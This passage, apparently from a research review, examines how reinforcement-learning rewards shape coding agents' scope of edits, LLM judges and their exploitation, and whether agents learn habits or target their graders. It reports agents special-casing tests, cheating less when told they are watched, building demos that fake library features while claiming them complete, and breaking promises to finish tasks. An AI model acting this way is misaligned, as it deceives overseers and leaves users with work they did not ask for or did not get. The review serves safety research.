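| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

The EA-GRPO and PreciseCoder rewards each remove most of the over-editing, and they can also provide a training signal when every attempt passes. Zhan and colleagues took the attempts from a PreciseCoder run and recalculated the advantages under each reward. All the advantages were zero in 65% of groups with the test-only reward, compared with 48% with EA-GRPO and 39% with PreciseCoder. In most of the groups that make up that 39%, all six attempts gave the same correct repair.

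The paper argues that penalizing edit size makes models somewhat worse at fixing bugs, because edit size has so little to do with passing. The evidence for this is inconsistent. Compared with models trained only on tests, models trained with EA-GRPO repaired 1.8 points fewer programs at 4B and 4.6 points fewer at 9B, but 1.0 point more at 27B. Ke and colleagues' own models did better with the penalty in three of four cases, and the model that Zhu and colleagues trained did better with their full reward. Zhan and colleagues also used the penalty settings that had worked best for a different model, which may have put EA-GRPO at a disadvantage.

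Smaller edits were not always safer. EA-GRPO broke more correct programs than test-only training at every model size, although it edited far fewer of them. PreciseCoder broke fewer than test-only training at 4B and 27B and about as many at 9B. Checking whether a change is useful may protect correct programs better than counting changed lines.

Adding only the recall part of PreciseCoder's reward to the test result reduced over-editing, even though recall doesn't penalize extra lines. The 4B model's average edit was 3.8 lines, compared with 13.8 under the test-only reward, and its pass rate was 57.2%, the highest of any reward tested. Recall may reduce over-editing because it requires an edit that the grader can match to the place where the reference fixes the bug, which a complete rewrite often won't provide.

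PreciseCoder's tendency to leave correct programs unchanged is harder to interpret. The 9B model left 52% of them unchanged when its reasoning reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, but only 14% when it stopped earlier. Zhan and colleagues think that it keeps proposing bugs and rejecting them. They may be right, but the model seldom decides early that a program is correct. With the prompt that allowed it to leave code unchanged, PreciseCoder's advantage over the untrained models was only 3 to 5 points.

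### When the model changes too little

A reward for small edits can also teach a model to leave work unfinished. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to make requested changes to functions in the Rust programming language. The tasks came from real pull requests, but other language models had first rewritten the functions. Models tend to make larger edits to code that another model wrote.

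The reward multiplies two scores. The similarity score is

R_sim = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m / D_h)

where D_m is the number of characters the model changed plus 1, multiplied by the number of lines it changed plus 1. D_h is the same quantity for the developer's original edit. The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed and still do, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass.

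A complete edit earns about 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's, but about 0.43 if it has twice as many characters and lines. Changing nothing earns about 0.6, more than the larger edit, provided that the old function still builds and passes its old tests.

After training, the model's edits were roughly half as large, and it completed more tasks on code written by the four other models. On code it had written itself, the share of edits that passed every test fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, though there were only 79 such tasks. It returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of all tasks. Doing so did not reliably earn the 0.6, because other parts of the project had already changed and the old function often failed to build.

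Zhong and colleagues also looked at individual edits. One task needed a single new case for a type of processor. The untrained model invented an unnecessary data type with invalid syntax, and the code didn't build. The trained model added only the case. In another task, a function had to use a new name for an error type. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained one kept the old name and made an unrelated change. The researchers found that the trained model often failed to apply a rename throughout the code. Cognition's criteria for thoroughness are meant to catch this kind of omission.

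The experiment has no run that rewards execution alone, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the similarity score and how much from practice on the tasks. Its baselines are the untrained model and the same model with a stricter prompt. The stricter prompt did not consistently make edits smaller. The omissions still suggest that penalizing edit size to reduce overreach is risky, since users also lose out when an agent does less than they asked.

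### How far the results reach

Most of these runs train small models to repair single functions or short programs with artificial bugs. There is some evidence that the smaller edits carry over to more realistic work. When Zhu and colleagues tested their Python-trained 4B model on real Java bugs, its average edit was 35 tokens instead of 52, with almost the same pass rate, but it fixed only about 7% of the bugs.

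Zhan and colleagues also tested their models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, without training them on it. The 9B model solved 25.9% of the problems before training, 28.1% after test-only training and 32.7% after PreciseCoder training. On solved problems, the test-only version's patches changed 58% more lines than the accepted patches, and PreciseCoder's changed 29% more.

On projects, test-only training made the 27B model's edits smaller but made it more likely to break code that needed no fix. The untrained model's patches exceeded the accepted ones by 62%, compared with 47% after test-only training and 42% for PreciseCoder. When the researchers applied the accepted patch before the agent started, leaving nothing to fix, the untrained model broke 11.0% of the projects, the test-only model 13.1% and PreciseCoder 8.9%. Test-only training had the opposite effects on short programs, where it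 slightly increased the 27B model's edits and reduced the damage. PreciseCoder did better than the untrained model in both settings.

They trained one 9B model as an agent that had up to five turns to view a file, replace text in it and submit the result. It repaired 56.3% of the programs with 67.4% precision. The agent had only one file and could not run commands, so it couldn't damage anything else. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a penalty for large patches in training on whole repositories, but it compares pass rates and doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on the patches.

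None of these experiments measures harm outside the code. An unnecessary line in a function the user asked the model to repair is also a milder problem than an action on something the user never mentioned. PreciseCoder would give attempts A and B the same reward if its grader received only the date function, because both make the same one-line repair there.

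## Judges that rank the attempts that pass

A grader that reads an agent's commands as well as its patch can tell attempt A from attempt B, because the record shows the rewritten configuration file and the deleted backup. Developers can use another language model, usually called a judge, as the grader and raise or lower the reward based on its assessment of each change. Like the agent, the judge has to infer the scope of the request from context, so it can make the same mistakes.

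Dong and colleagues make this easier by showing the judge all the attempts at a task together. If two other attempts passed without touching the configuration file, the judge has good evidence that the repair didn't need a new one. Nobody has to list the permitted changes beforehand.

### From a ranking to a reward

A framework called GAGAR starts grading once all the attempts in a group have finished. The judge is an agent that works in a shared workspace containing the task, the repository, and each attempt's commands, patch and test results. It reads a summary of every attempt, looks more closely at the parts that seem important, and can run its own checks. It must cite evidence for any negative assessment. It ranks only the passing attempts, using the failed ones as context.

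The judge marks each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria. A weighted average of the marks gives the initial order:

W = 0.30 × approach + 0.25 × precision + 0.20 × minimality + 0.15 × side effects + 0.10 × consistency

The approach mark depends on whether the repair deals with the cause of the problem, and the precision mark on whether it changes the right places and covers the required behavior. Unrelated refactoring and redundant code lower the minimality mark, while changes to unrelated behavior and new risks in important code lower the side-effects mark. The consistency mark depends on whether the repair follows the project's conventions. Scope therefore mainly affects two criteria, which together make up 35% of the average.

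The marks also sort the attempts into three tiers, and the tier and rank determine a factor f for each attempt:

| Tier | Condition | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Top | At least 4 on every criterion, with no severe process problem or unresolved regression | 1 for the best, 0.9 for the others |
| Middle | Everything between the other two tiers | From 0.85 for the best down to 0.4 for the worst |
| Bottom | An unrequested rewrite, a workaround aimed at the tests, the lowest mark for approach, or 2 or less on both minimality and side effects | 0.2 |

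GAGAR then divides the credit among the passing attempts in proportion to their factors. If A_i is the advantage from the tests and f̄ is the average factor among the passing attempts, a passing attempt gets

A_i × f_i / f̄

and a failing attempt keeps its old advantage. Suppose three attempts in a group of six pass, and the judge gives them factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4. The average factor is 0.75.

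| Attempt | Factor | Advantage from tests | Discounted only | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Middle pass | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.567 |
| Worst pass | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| Each of three failures | none | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum over the group | | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |

Redistribution keeps the total credit for the passing attempts at 1.5 units. Multiplying by the factors without redistributing would remove a quarter of that credit and leave the penalties for failure unchanged.

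In practice, Dong and colleagues cap the multiplier 1/f̄ at 1.5 and then shift all the advantages so they average zero again. The multiplier in the example is 1.33, so the cap has no effect.

### An overreaching pass still earns credit

The worst pass in the table still has a positive advantage, so training still makes it more likely. Attempt B would also keep a positive advantage if the judge put it in the bottom tier and gave A a factor of 1. The cap would apply, and A's advantage would rise from 0.5 to 0.775 while B's would fall from 0.5 to 0.175. Attempts C and D, which left the configuration file and the backup alone, would each get −0.475.

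A habit can still become less common, because some of the attempts with that habit fail. In the earlier group of eight, four attempts pass and four touch extra files. Suppose the judge puts every pass that touches extra files in the bottom tier and gives the other passes a factor of 1.

| Passes with extra files | Failures with extra files | Covariance, tests only | Covariance with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
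| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.125 | +0.044 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | −0.075 |

By the Price equation, the ranking would make a habit unrelated to passing less common. A habit as strongly correlated with passing as the one in the first row would still spread, but about a third as fast as without the ranking. A lenient judge has much less effect. If it puts all the passes that have extra files in the middle tier, each gets a factor of 0.85, and the covariance is +0.117 for the correlated habit and −0.010 for the unrelated one.

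Easy tasks provide no signal about scope, because GAGAR drops every group in which all the attempts pass. Keeping those groups would not help, since their advantages are zero and multiplying them by a factor would leave them at zero. An agent that always fixes the date bug but deletes the backup half the time would get no correction from that task. This is a serious gap, because much everyday use presumably consists of requests that an agent can handle reliably.

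On the hardest tasks, often only one attempt passes, so the judge has no other successful repair to compare it with. A lone pass in the middle tier keeps its full advantage, because its factor is also the average. In the bottom tier, the cap lowers a lone pass's advantage, which in a group of six would be 0.347 instead of 0.833.

A simpler rule would be to use the factor itself as the reward. Three passing attempts with factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4 and no failures would then have advantages of +0.25, +0.10 and −0.35. A bad enough pass could also get a negative advantage in a group that includes failures. The edit-size penalties that Ke and colleagues used work similarly. Dong and colleagues discuss the rule but don't include it in their comparison runs. They prefer redistribution, partly because they don't want to punish passing attempts or change the advantages of failing ones. But being able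 to punish a pass may be useful for correcting overreach.

### What happened in training

Dong and colleagues trained two copies of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 310 billion parameters, on coding tasks, one using test results alone and the other using GAGAR. They tested both on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks (not the agent of the same name).

The pass rate of the model trained on tests alone fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, and the team stopped the run. Its attempts had grown longer, and more of them were hitting the length limit. The GAGAR model's pass rate was 62.2% by step 28 and peaked at 63.4% at step 44. At step 28 it used 111.6 turns per task, compared with 132.3 for the model trained on tests alone. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repository problems, the model trained on tests alone stayed at about 59%, while the GAGAR model reached 62.5%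 with further training.

A third run applied the discounts without redistributing the credit. The penalties for failure then outweighed the rewards for success, as in the "discounted only" column above. By step 30, the average training attempt grew from about 47,000 to 114,000 tokens, compared with 70,000 under the full method. The model's choices also became much more random. Its DeepSWE pass rate dropped from 56.5% to 48.8% within two steps and was back at 56.2% by step 28.

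The run with the supposedly harmful discounts was six points ahead of the test-only run at step 28. Only large differences mean much here, because pass rates moved this much in two steps and each method apparently had only one run. The runs support keeping the total credit fixed when a judge discounts some passes. They don't show that attention to scope made training more stable, because the ranking also rewards better approaches and marks down severe process problems. Ranking on the approach criterion alone would help separate these effects.

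The direct evidence on scope comes from a review of 30 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored up to three attempts per task from each model on the same five criteria, with the attempts in random order and their source hidden. At step 28, the average score was 4.03 for GAGAR and 3.70 for training on tests alone. Among passing attempts, the GAGAR model won 69.8% of comparisons on average. The clearest improvements over the checkpoints reviewed were in precision, minimality and side effects.

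These are the right marks to hope to improve, but the reviewer used the training judge's criteria, and the team's first version had used Claude Opus 5 as the training judge. If the trained model had learned to look tidy to a judge of this kind, the review could easily miss it. Step 28 is also when the other model was performing worst. Reviews of the patches by maintainers, or a count of changed files and destructive commands, would be stronger evidence.

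Xiaomi also used GAGAR in much larger runs that mixed coding with other work. There is no matching run without it, so the final scores can't show what it contributed.

### A judge for how agents check their work

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, an open framework for training agents from Microsoft Research, added a judge for a different reason. They wanted to distinguish an agent that reproduces the bug and verifies its repair from one that gets lucky. Their judge reads the whole attempt and gives seven scores between 0 and 1, and the process reward is

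r = 0.15 R1 + 0.18 R2 + 0.12 R3 + 0.15 R4 + 0.14 R5 + 0.12 R6 + 0.14 R7

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R1 | Whether the patch is minimal, fixes the cause, and stays in files the agent has read |
| R2 | Whether the agent's own tests reproduce the reported problem |
| R3 | How many relevant cases those tests cover |
| R4 | Whether they make precise checks instead of just printing a message |
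| R5 | Whether a wrong patch would fail them |
| R6 | Whether the agent checked that existing behavior still works |
| R7 | Whether the checks really ran and the agent acted on failures |

Only R1 addresses scope directly, and it has a weight of 0.15. An agent that loses all of R1 for a sprawling patch can make up for it by raising each of the other scores by about 0.18. A sprawling repair with excellent tests could score 0.85, compared with as little as 0.15 for a clean repair with no testing. R6 may reduce side effects indirectly, since an agent that runs the existing tests can discover that it broke something. But R1 assesses the final patch, so deleting a backup that the patch doesn't record might not lower the agent's score.

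The process reward had a small measured effect on solving problems. Before training, the Qwen3.5 model solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on test outcomes, with attempts chosen to balance passes and failures, raised this to 69.1%, and training with the process reward raised it to 69.7%. The 0.6-point difference is three problems out of 500.

Peng and colleagues also report that the judge's average reward rose to 0.76 during training, as did its scores for fix quality and several kinds of self-checking. They conclude that the reward improved verification as well as the solve rate. That may be right, but the scores come from the same judge that supplied the training reward. The paper doesn't report whether patches became smaller or whether agents made fewer changes outside the project.

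Other designs for coding agents put scope more directly into the judge's instructions. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an auxiliary model writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each issue. The rubric can name the files and functions that should be relevant, the kind of edit needed and behavior that must stay the same. A judge could then mark down an edit to an unrelated configuration file. But the rubric is a prediction, so a good repair in an unexpected place could also lose marks. The judge in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is given the accepted patch when it scores an agent's actions. The patch helps the judge tell where the repair belongs, but may bias it against other solutions that are just as good.

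### The price of a careful judge

Running tests takes little computation compared with having a large model read hundreds of commands. In the first version of GAGAR, Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds to grade one group. Dong and colleagues replaced it with their own grader, a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which takes about 600 seconds. They also let grading overlap with new attempts at other tasks. Grading 100 groups one after another would still take almost 17 hours at that speed. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters, more than three times as many as the Flash model it was grading.

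Developers can economize by using a weaker judge during training. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning projects for agents to repair, uses Claude Opus 4.8 for single reviews of finished work and the faster Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge progress during training. Its training environment can also subtract a penalty based on a review of the repository, but the penalty was switched off in every reported training run, so it did not affect what the agents learned in those runs.

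### When the judge is wrong

Training with a cheap judge can also teach a model the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. A judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one version of the experiment and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in another. Three stronger models then checked the results.

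At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore helped a lot, but a fair amount of the new credit was still undeserved.

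Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer never stated, or accepted answers that were only roughly on topic. The first mistake is easy to make with a scope criterion, because a patch can consist mostly of necessary changes and still include one that nobody wanted.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model would find weaknesses they had planted in a judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on health questions without the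 bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The timing fits the Price equation. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or slightly more common in good ones, began to spread quickly after 68 to 116 steps. Two that were clearly more common in bad answers took 460 and 478 steps. If judges of code have a similar bias, for example toward long explanations of why a change was necessary, agents will probably discover it sooner when good repairs also tend to come with long explanations.

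GAGAR limits the damage in a way that the experiments on medical and science answers could not. An attempt that fails the tests gets no positive credit from GAGAR, however much the judge likes it, and the passing attempts compete for a nearly fixed total. Fooling the judge can raise an attempt's factor from 0.2 to 1, but can't replace a working repair. This protects the part of the task that the tests cover. On scope, where tests say little, the judge's opinion is usually all there is. An agent could learn to avoid unnecessary changes or to make them look necessary, and both would raise its rank. (Whether agents go further and form a model of what their grader wants is a separate question.)

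A judge that works well at the start of training may also become less reliable as the agent improves. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave fixed judges patches from 35 coding agents and compared their verdicts with test results. The judges wrongly accepted more of the failing patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even on the same tasks. When comparisons between an older and a newer version of an agent were corrected using the judge's error rates on the older version, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li didn't train any agents, but an agent in training also changes while its judge stays the same.

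A judge can disagree with the reward without being wrong. On customer-service tasks, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the reward ignored. The reward compares databases, so it can't show whether the habit mattered. Penalizing such habits is one reason to use a judge, but someone has to check that it penalizes the right ones.

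Researchers have proposed several ways to make judges harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. Removing 30 to 50% worked best, and it narrowed the gap between the training judge and a stronger one on medical and science questions.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts.
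- Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the moment when exploitation begins.
- Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions of an agent instead of relying on the judge's past accuracy.

These methods help enforce the criteria a developer has written down. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge didn't prevent problems the rubric left out. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly in completeness, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

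A rubric for code has a similar gap if it describes only the patch. GAGAR's criteria are mostly about the implementation, but its judge also reads the commands and can flag severe process problems. These could include deleting the only copy of a file or sending an unwanted message. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the judge catches such actions. One could measure this by planting some in attempts that pass.

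## Whether agents learn habits or learn to aim at the grader

An agent that loses reward for unnecessary edits may learn to make fewer of them. It may instead learn to work out what the grader checks and avoid such edits only where it expects a check. Because the training software grades every attempt, the agent can earn the same reward either way, and the difference may appear only when it works for a user.

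A grader that ignores scope could also teach an agent either a habit or a way of aiming at the grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that traits that go along with passing tend to become more common during training, and wide editing could be such a trait. The agent would then edit widely whether or not anyone was checking. But training could also teach the agent to work out what will pass, in which case it would edit widely only on tasks where that seemed to help.

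Researchers call an agent's tendency to aim at the grader reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores training attempts, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed agent. An agent that always edits five files because this used to work is not reward-seeking, however well it scores. The tendency can depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

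### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Habit of editing widely | Aiming at the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt announces a check on scope | Edits stay wide | Edits become narrower |
| The agent expects no check | Edits stay wide | Hard to predict, since there is no grader to satisfy |
| The checker rewards narrow edits, but the user wants a broad cleanup | Edits stay wide | Edits become narrower, against the user's wishes |

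An agent that aims at the grader can do too little as well as too much. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and stop as soon as those pass. They leave edge cases uncovered, though they don't tamper with anything or hard-code answers. Fu observed this while training and evaluating large coding agents and doesn't say how common it was.

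One transcript from Højmark and colleagues shows an agent aiming at the grader. A training version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, found a grading script in its sandbox and added unrelated text-processing code because the script checked for it. A general habit of editing widely would not explain this addition, though someone who saw only the patch would call it over-editing. The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

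The first row of the table is hard to test because announcing a check also tells the agent what somebody wants, so an agent that tries to follow the user's wishes would narrow its edits too.

### What an announced check changes

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested how announcements affect a form of test cheating. Each of 60 programming tasks had one visible test that required a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by writing an exception for that test. Ghosh ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the tasks with and without an announcement, which was one sentence added to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task).

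| What the extra sentence said | Tasks passed by cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

On 30 tasks with correct tests, the model passed 28 or 29 whatever the prompt said. Its cheating was therefore not a habit that persisted regardless of the prompt. But the most effective sentence didn't mention an observer. Ghosh concludes that the results can't show whether the model responded to the expectation of being caught or to a reminder of how to behave.

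In a follow-up, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but also gave it a second shell, falsely described as private and unrecorded. If the model cheated less only to avoid detection, it might have moved some of the cheating to the private shell. The model cheated on 4 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice and 24 when it had neither. It wrote none of those four cheats through the private shell.

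This is weak evidence that the model wasn't avoiding detection, because the exception has to be in the submitted file, where a reviewer could find it whichever shell the model used. The experiment also had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift that restored half of the lost cheating. A better test for overreach would use an action that leaves no trace in the submitted work, such as reading a credentials file.

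### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues studied the case in the last row of the table, where the grader rewards something different from what someone else wants. They first tried stating both preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognized the conflict as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 wrote the code that users supposedly preferred because it inferred that the evaluation was testing for that.

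They therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 9,200 for each copy. One copy learned that OpenAI's coding graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

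Both copies then worked on the same coding tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. Let R_1 be the share of answers with list comprehensions from the first copy, and R_2 the share from the second. The measure is

grader gap = R_1 − R_2

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. A model with a fixed habit of writing loops would have a gap of 0. For their main comparison, the researchers replaced each R with its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a style that a model almost always or almost never uses has little room to change.

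The opposing preference is essential because when the researchers instilled only one preference at a time in earlier trials, models often inferred that other people shared it. A model that believed only that graders liked list comprehensions might have written them to please users.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and every possible pair from among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each version, or 144 in total.

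Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three opponents between the early and late versions of the model, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to every authority it had read about.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one evaluation, the agent can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

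| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Breaking the promise resembles overreach, since the agent takes an unauthorized step to finish the job. The late version kept its promise almost every time when it believed the grader cared about honesty, even though it also believed the company's leadership wanted the task done. A habit of finishing no matter what would have given similar rates in both columns.

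The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents about a task-focused grader did little to make it less honest. The large change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A developer would hope for roughly this effect from a scope check, but here the restraint depended on the model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

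### How far the o3 results reach

The increase was least certain on the most ordinary work, a set of 133 programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. The estimated probability that the gap had grown on these exercises was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the opponent, compared with close to 1 on short Python tasks. Ten of the 14 evaluations put the coding task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, because the researchers expected ambiguous situations to produce more reasoning about graders.

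The late version also mentioned the invented documents more often in its reasoning, which could have widened the gap by itself. The overall increase remained among attempts in which the model recalled the documents correctly, but on each of the ten added evaluations, such attempts made up at most 1.1% of the early version's total.

The results come from one run, and these versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. The paper has no matching run with a different grader, so it can't show whether graders that ignore scope produce more reward-seeking than graders that check it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, because tracking the grader helps an agent score well under almost any reward.

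Two other models in the paper are a closer test of pass/fail rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on coding tasks, rewarding them only when their solutions passed unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. When choosing between list comprehensions and loops, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Training on a pass/fail reward can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader, at least when the model can tamper with the tests. It is still unclear whether the same happens when it can't.

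A separate OpenAI post supports the trend in o3. It reports that the model reasoned more about how its tasks were graded or overseen as capabilities training went on, in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. But such reasoning need not lead to cheating. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical response, quotes the researchers' own statement that successful reward hacking remained very low over the same part of training.

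### A library built for its tests

An agent's finished work can also show whether it aimed to pass a check at the expense of the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework in another. Both agents used the GitHub Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The researchers requested a library of reusable components and provided the original code as the specification.

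The researchers scored the results with 222 hidden tests, which operate the table in a browser. A library can't run in a browser by itself, so the tests need a demo application that uses it. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In another, they could run them and see each test's name and result, but the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that caution and some other guidance. Each agent did three runs under each condition, for a total of 18.

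Without access to the tests, the agents passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, they passed 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests, and its library later passed 161.

The researchers also audited four parts of each product: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For each part, they checked whether the demo called the library or had its own code for it. A user who installed the library would not get any behavior that existed only in the demo.

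| Runs in which the demo did the work of at least one part itself | No tests | Tests with the caution | Tests without the caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the 12 runs with tests available, the audit found 20 such parts out of 48. For 12 of them, the library contained working code that the demo never used. For the other eight, the library had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among its implemented features.

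To check the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled the relevant library code and ran the tests again. In all 12 cases of unused code, every test that had passed still passed. They did the same for three parts where the demo did use the library, and fewer tests passed for each. For example, disabling the resizing code in one of Claude's libraries reduced passing resize tests from 29 to 17.

The zeros in the "no tests" column are partly due to the method. Those runs left no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected it themselves. It is fairer to compare whether the library contained the code at all. By that measure, eight of 48 parts were missing when the agents had access to the tests, and apparently one of 24 when they did not. The difference still suggests that the tests were the cause, but 18 runs on one task can't give a reliable rate.

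In four of its six runs with tests, including all three with the caution, Claude delivered a library that the demo fully used. GPT-5.5 instead did the work in the demo in all five runs in which it used the tests. In one of them, it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". That plan sounds like aiming at the grader, but an agent with a habit of working through failing tests until they pass could have built the same demo.

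Ma and colleagues' experiment observed two finished agents, and they leave open whether training on test results produced the behavior. The agents mostly failed by leaving out part of what the user asked for, which is the opposite of overreach.

### What a scope check would teach

Whether agents learn habits or aim at the grader affects how well a scope check in training would protect users. Suppose that half of an agent's attempts follow a rule of always leaving unrelated files alone, and the other half follow a rule of doing so only when a check seems likely. If a check seems likely in every training task, both rules produce the same behavior and the same rewards. Following the first rule then has zero covariance with the advantage, so training with even a perfect scope check leaves the mix at half and half.

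The developer could make some training tasks look unmonitored while grading them as usual. Suppose 10% of tasks look this way, attempts under the second rule touch extra files on those tasks, and the penalty is 0.5. The second rule then earns 0.05 less reward on average. With a step size of 0.1, the odds in favor of the first rule grow by about 0.5% per update, and after 1,000 updates more than 99% of attempts follow it.

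This assumes that the agent keeps mistaking those tasks for unmonitored ones. If it learns that they carry the same penalty, it will treat them as monitored, and the two rules will again earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about alignment training in general. It may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings, and more varied examples may not help if the model correctly predicts what each grader rewards.

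*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments and found that language models could learn to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the usual performance score stayed the same or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

The experiments that rewarded small edits don't show whether their models learned to keep edits small or to do whatever the grader rewards. Zhan and colleagues found smaller edits on new programs and on SWE-bench Verified, but a model could recognize both as the kind of task that someone grades. The same uncertainty applies when a judge scores scope during training. To tell the two apart, a developer could repeat the same tasks with an announced scope check, with no announcement, and with a credible statement that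 nobody will review the work. Højmark and colleagues' method could also test this without relying on the prompt, by instilling the belief that graders reward narrow edits while users want broad cleanups, and separately the reverse belief.

The two kinds of agent also need different safeguards after training. If an agent overreaches from habit, telling it that someone will review its work may not help much, and the developer has to train the habit out or give the agent a clear instruction. If it aims at the grader, announcing a review or adding a monitor can restrain it without retraining, but only to the extent that the agent believes the check is real and knows what it covers. An agent like the one in attempt B, told that a reviewer will read its patch, would have a reason to leave the configuration file alone, but not to avoid deleting the backup if the patch doesn't record the deletion.

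## Overreach that the mechanism predicts

A pass/fail reward should favor any kind of overreach that makes passing more likely. In ordinary coding tasks, four kinds probably do: getting past an obstacle, using whatever access is available, acting on a guess instead of asking, and changing code when the user only asked a question. Deployed agents do all four. Showing that their training rewards are the reason is harder, because AI companies disclose little about those rewards and don't appear to have published overreach rates for the same commercial model before and after reinforcement learning.

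### Continuing real coding sessions

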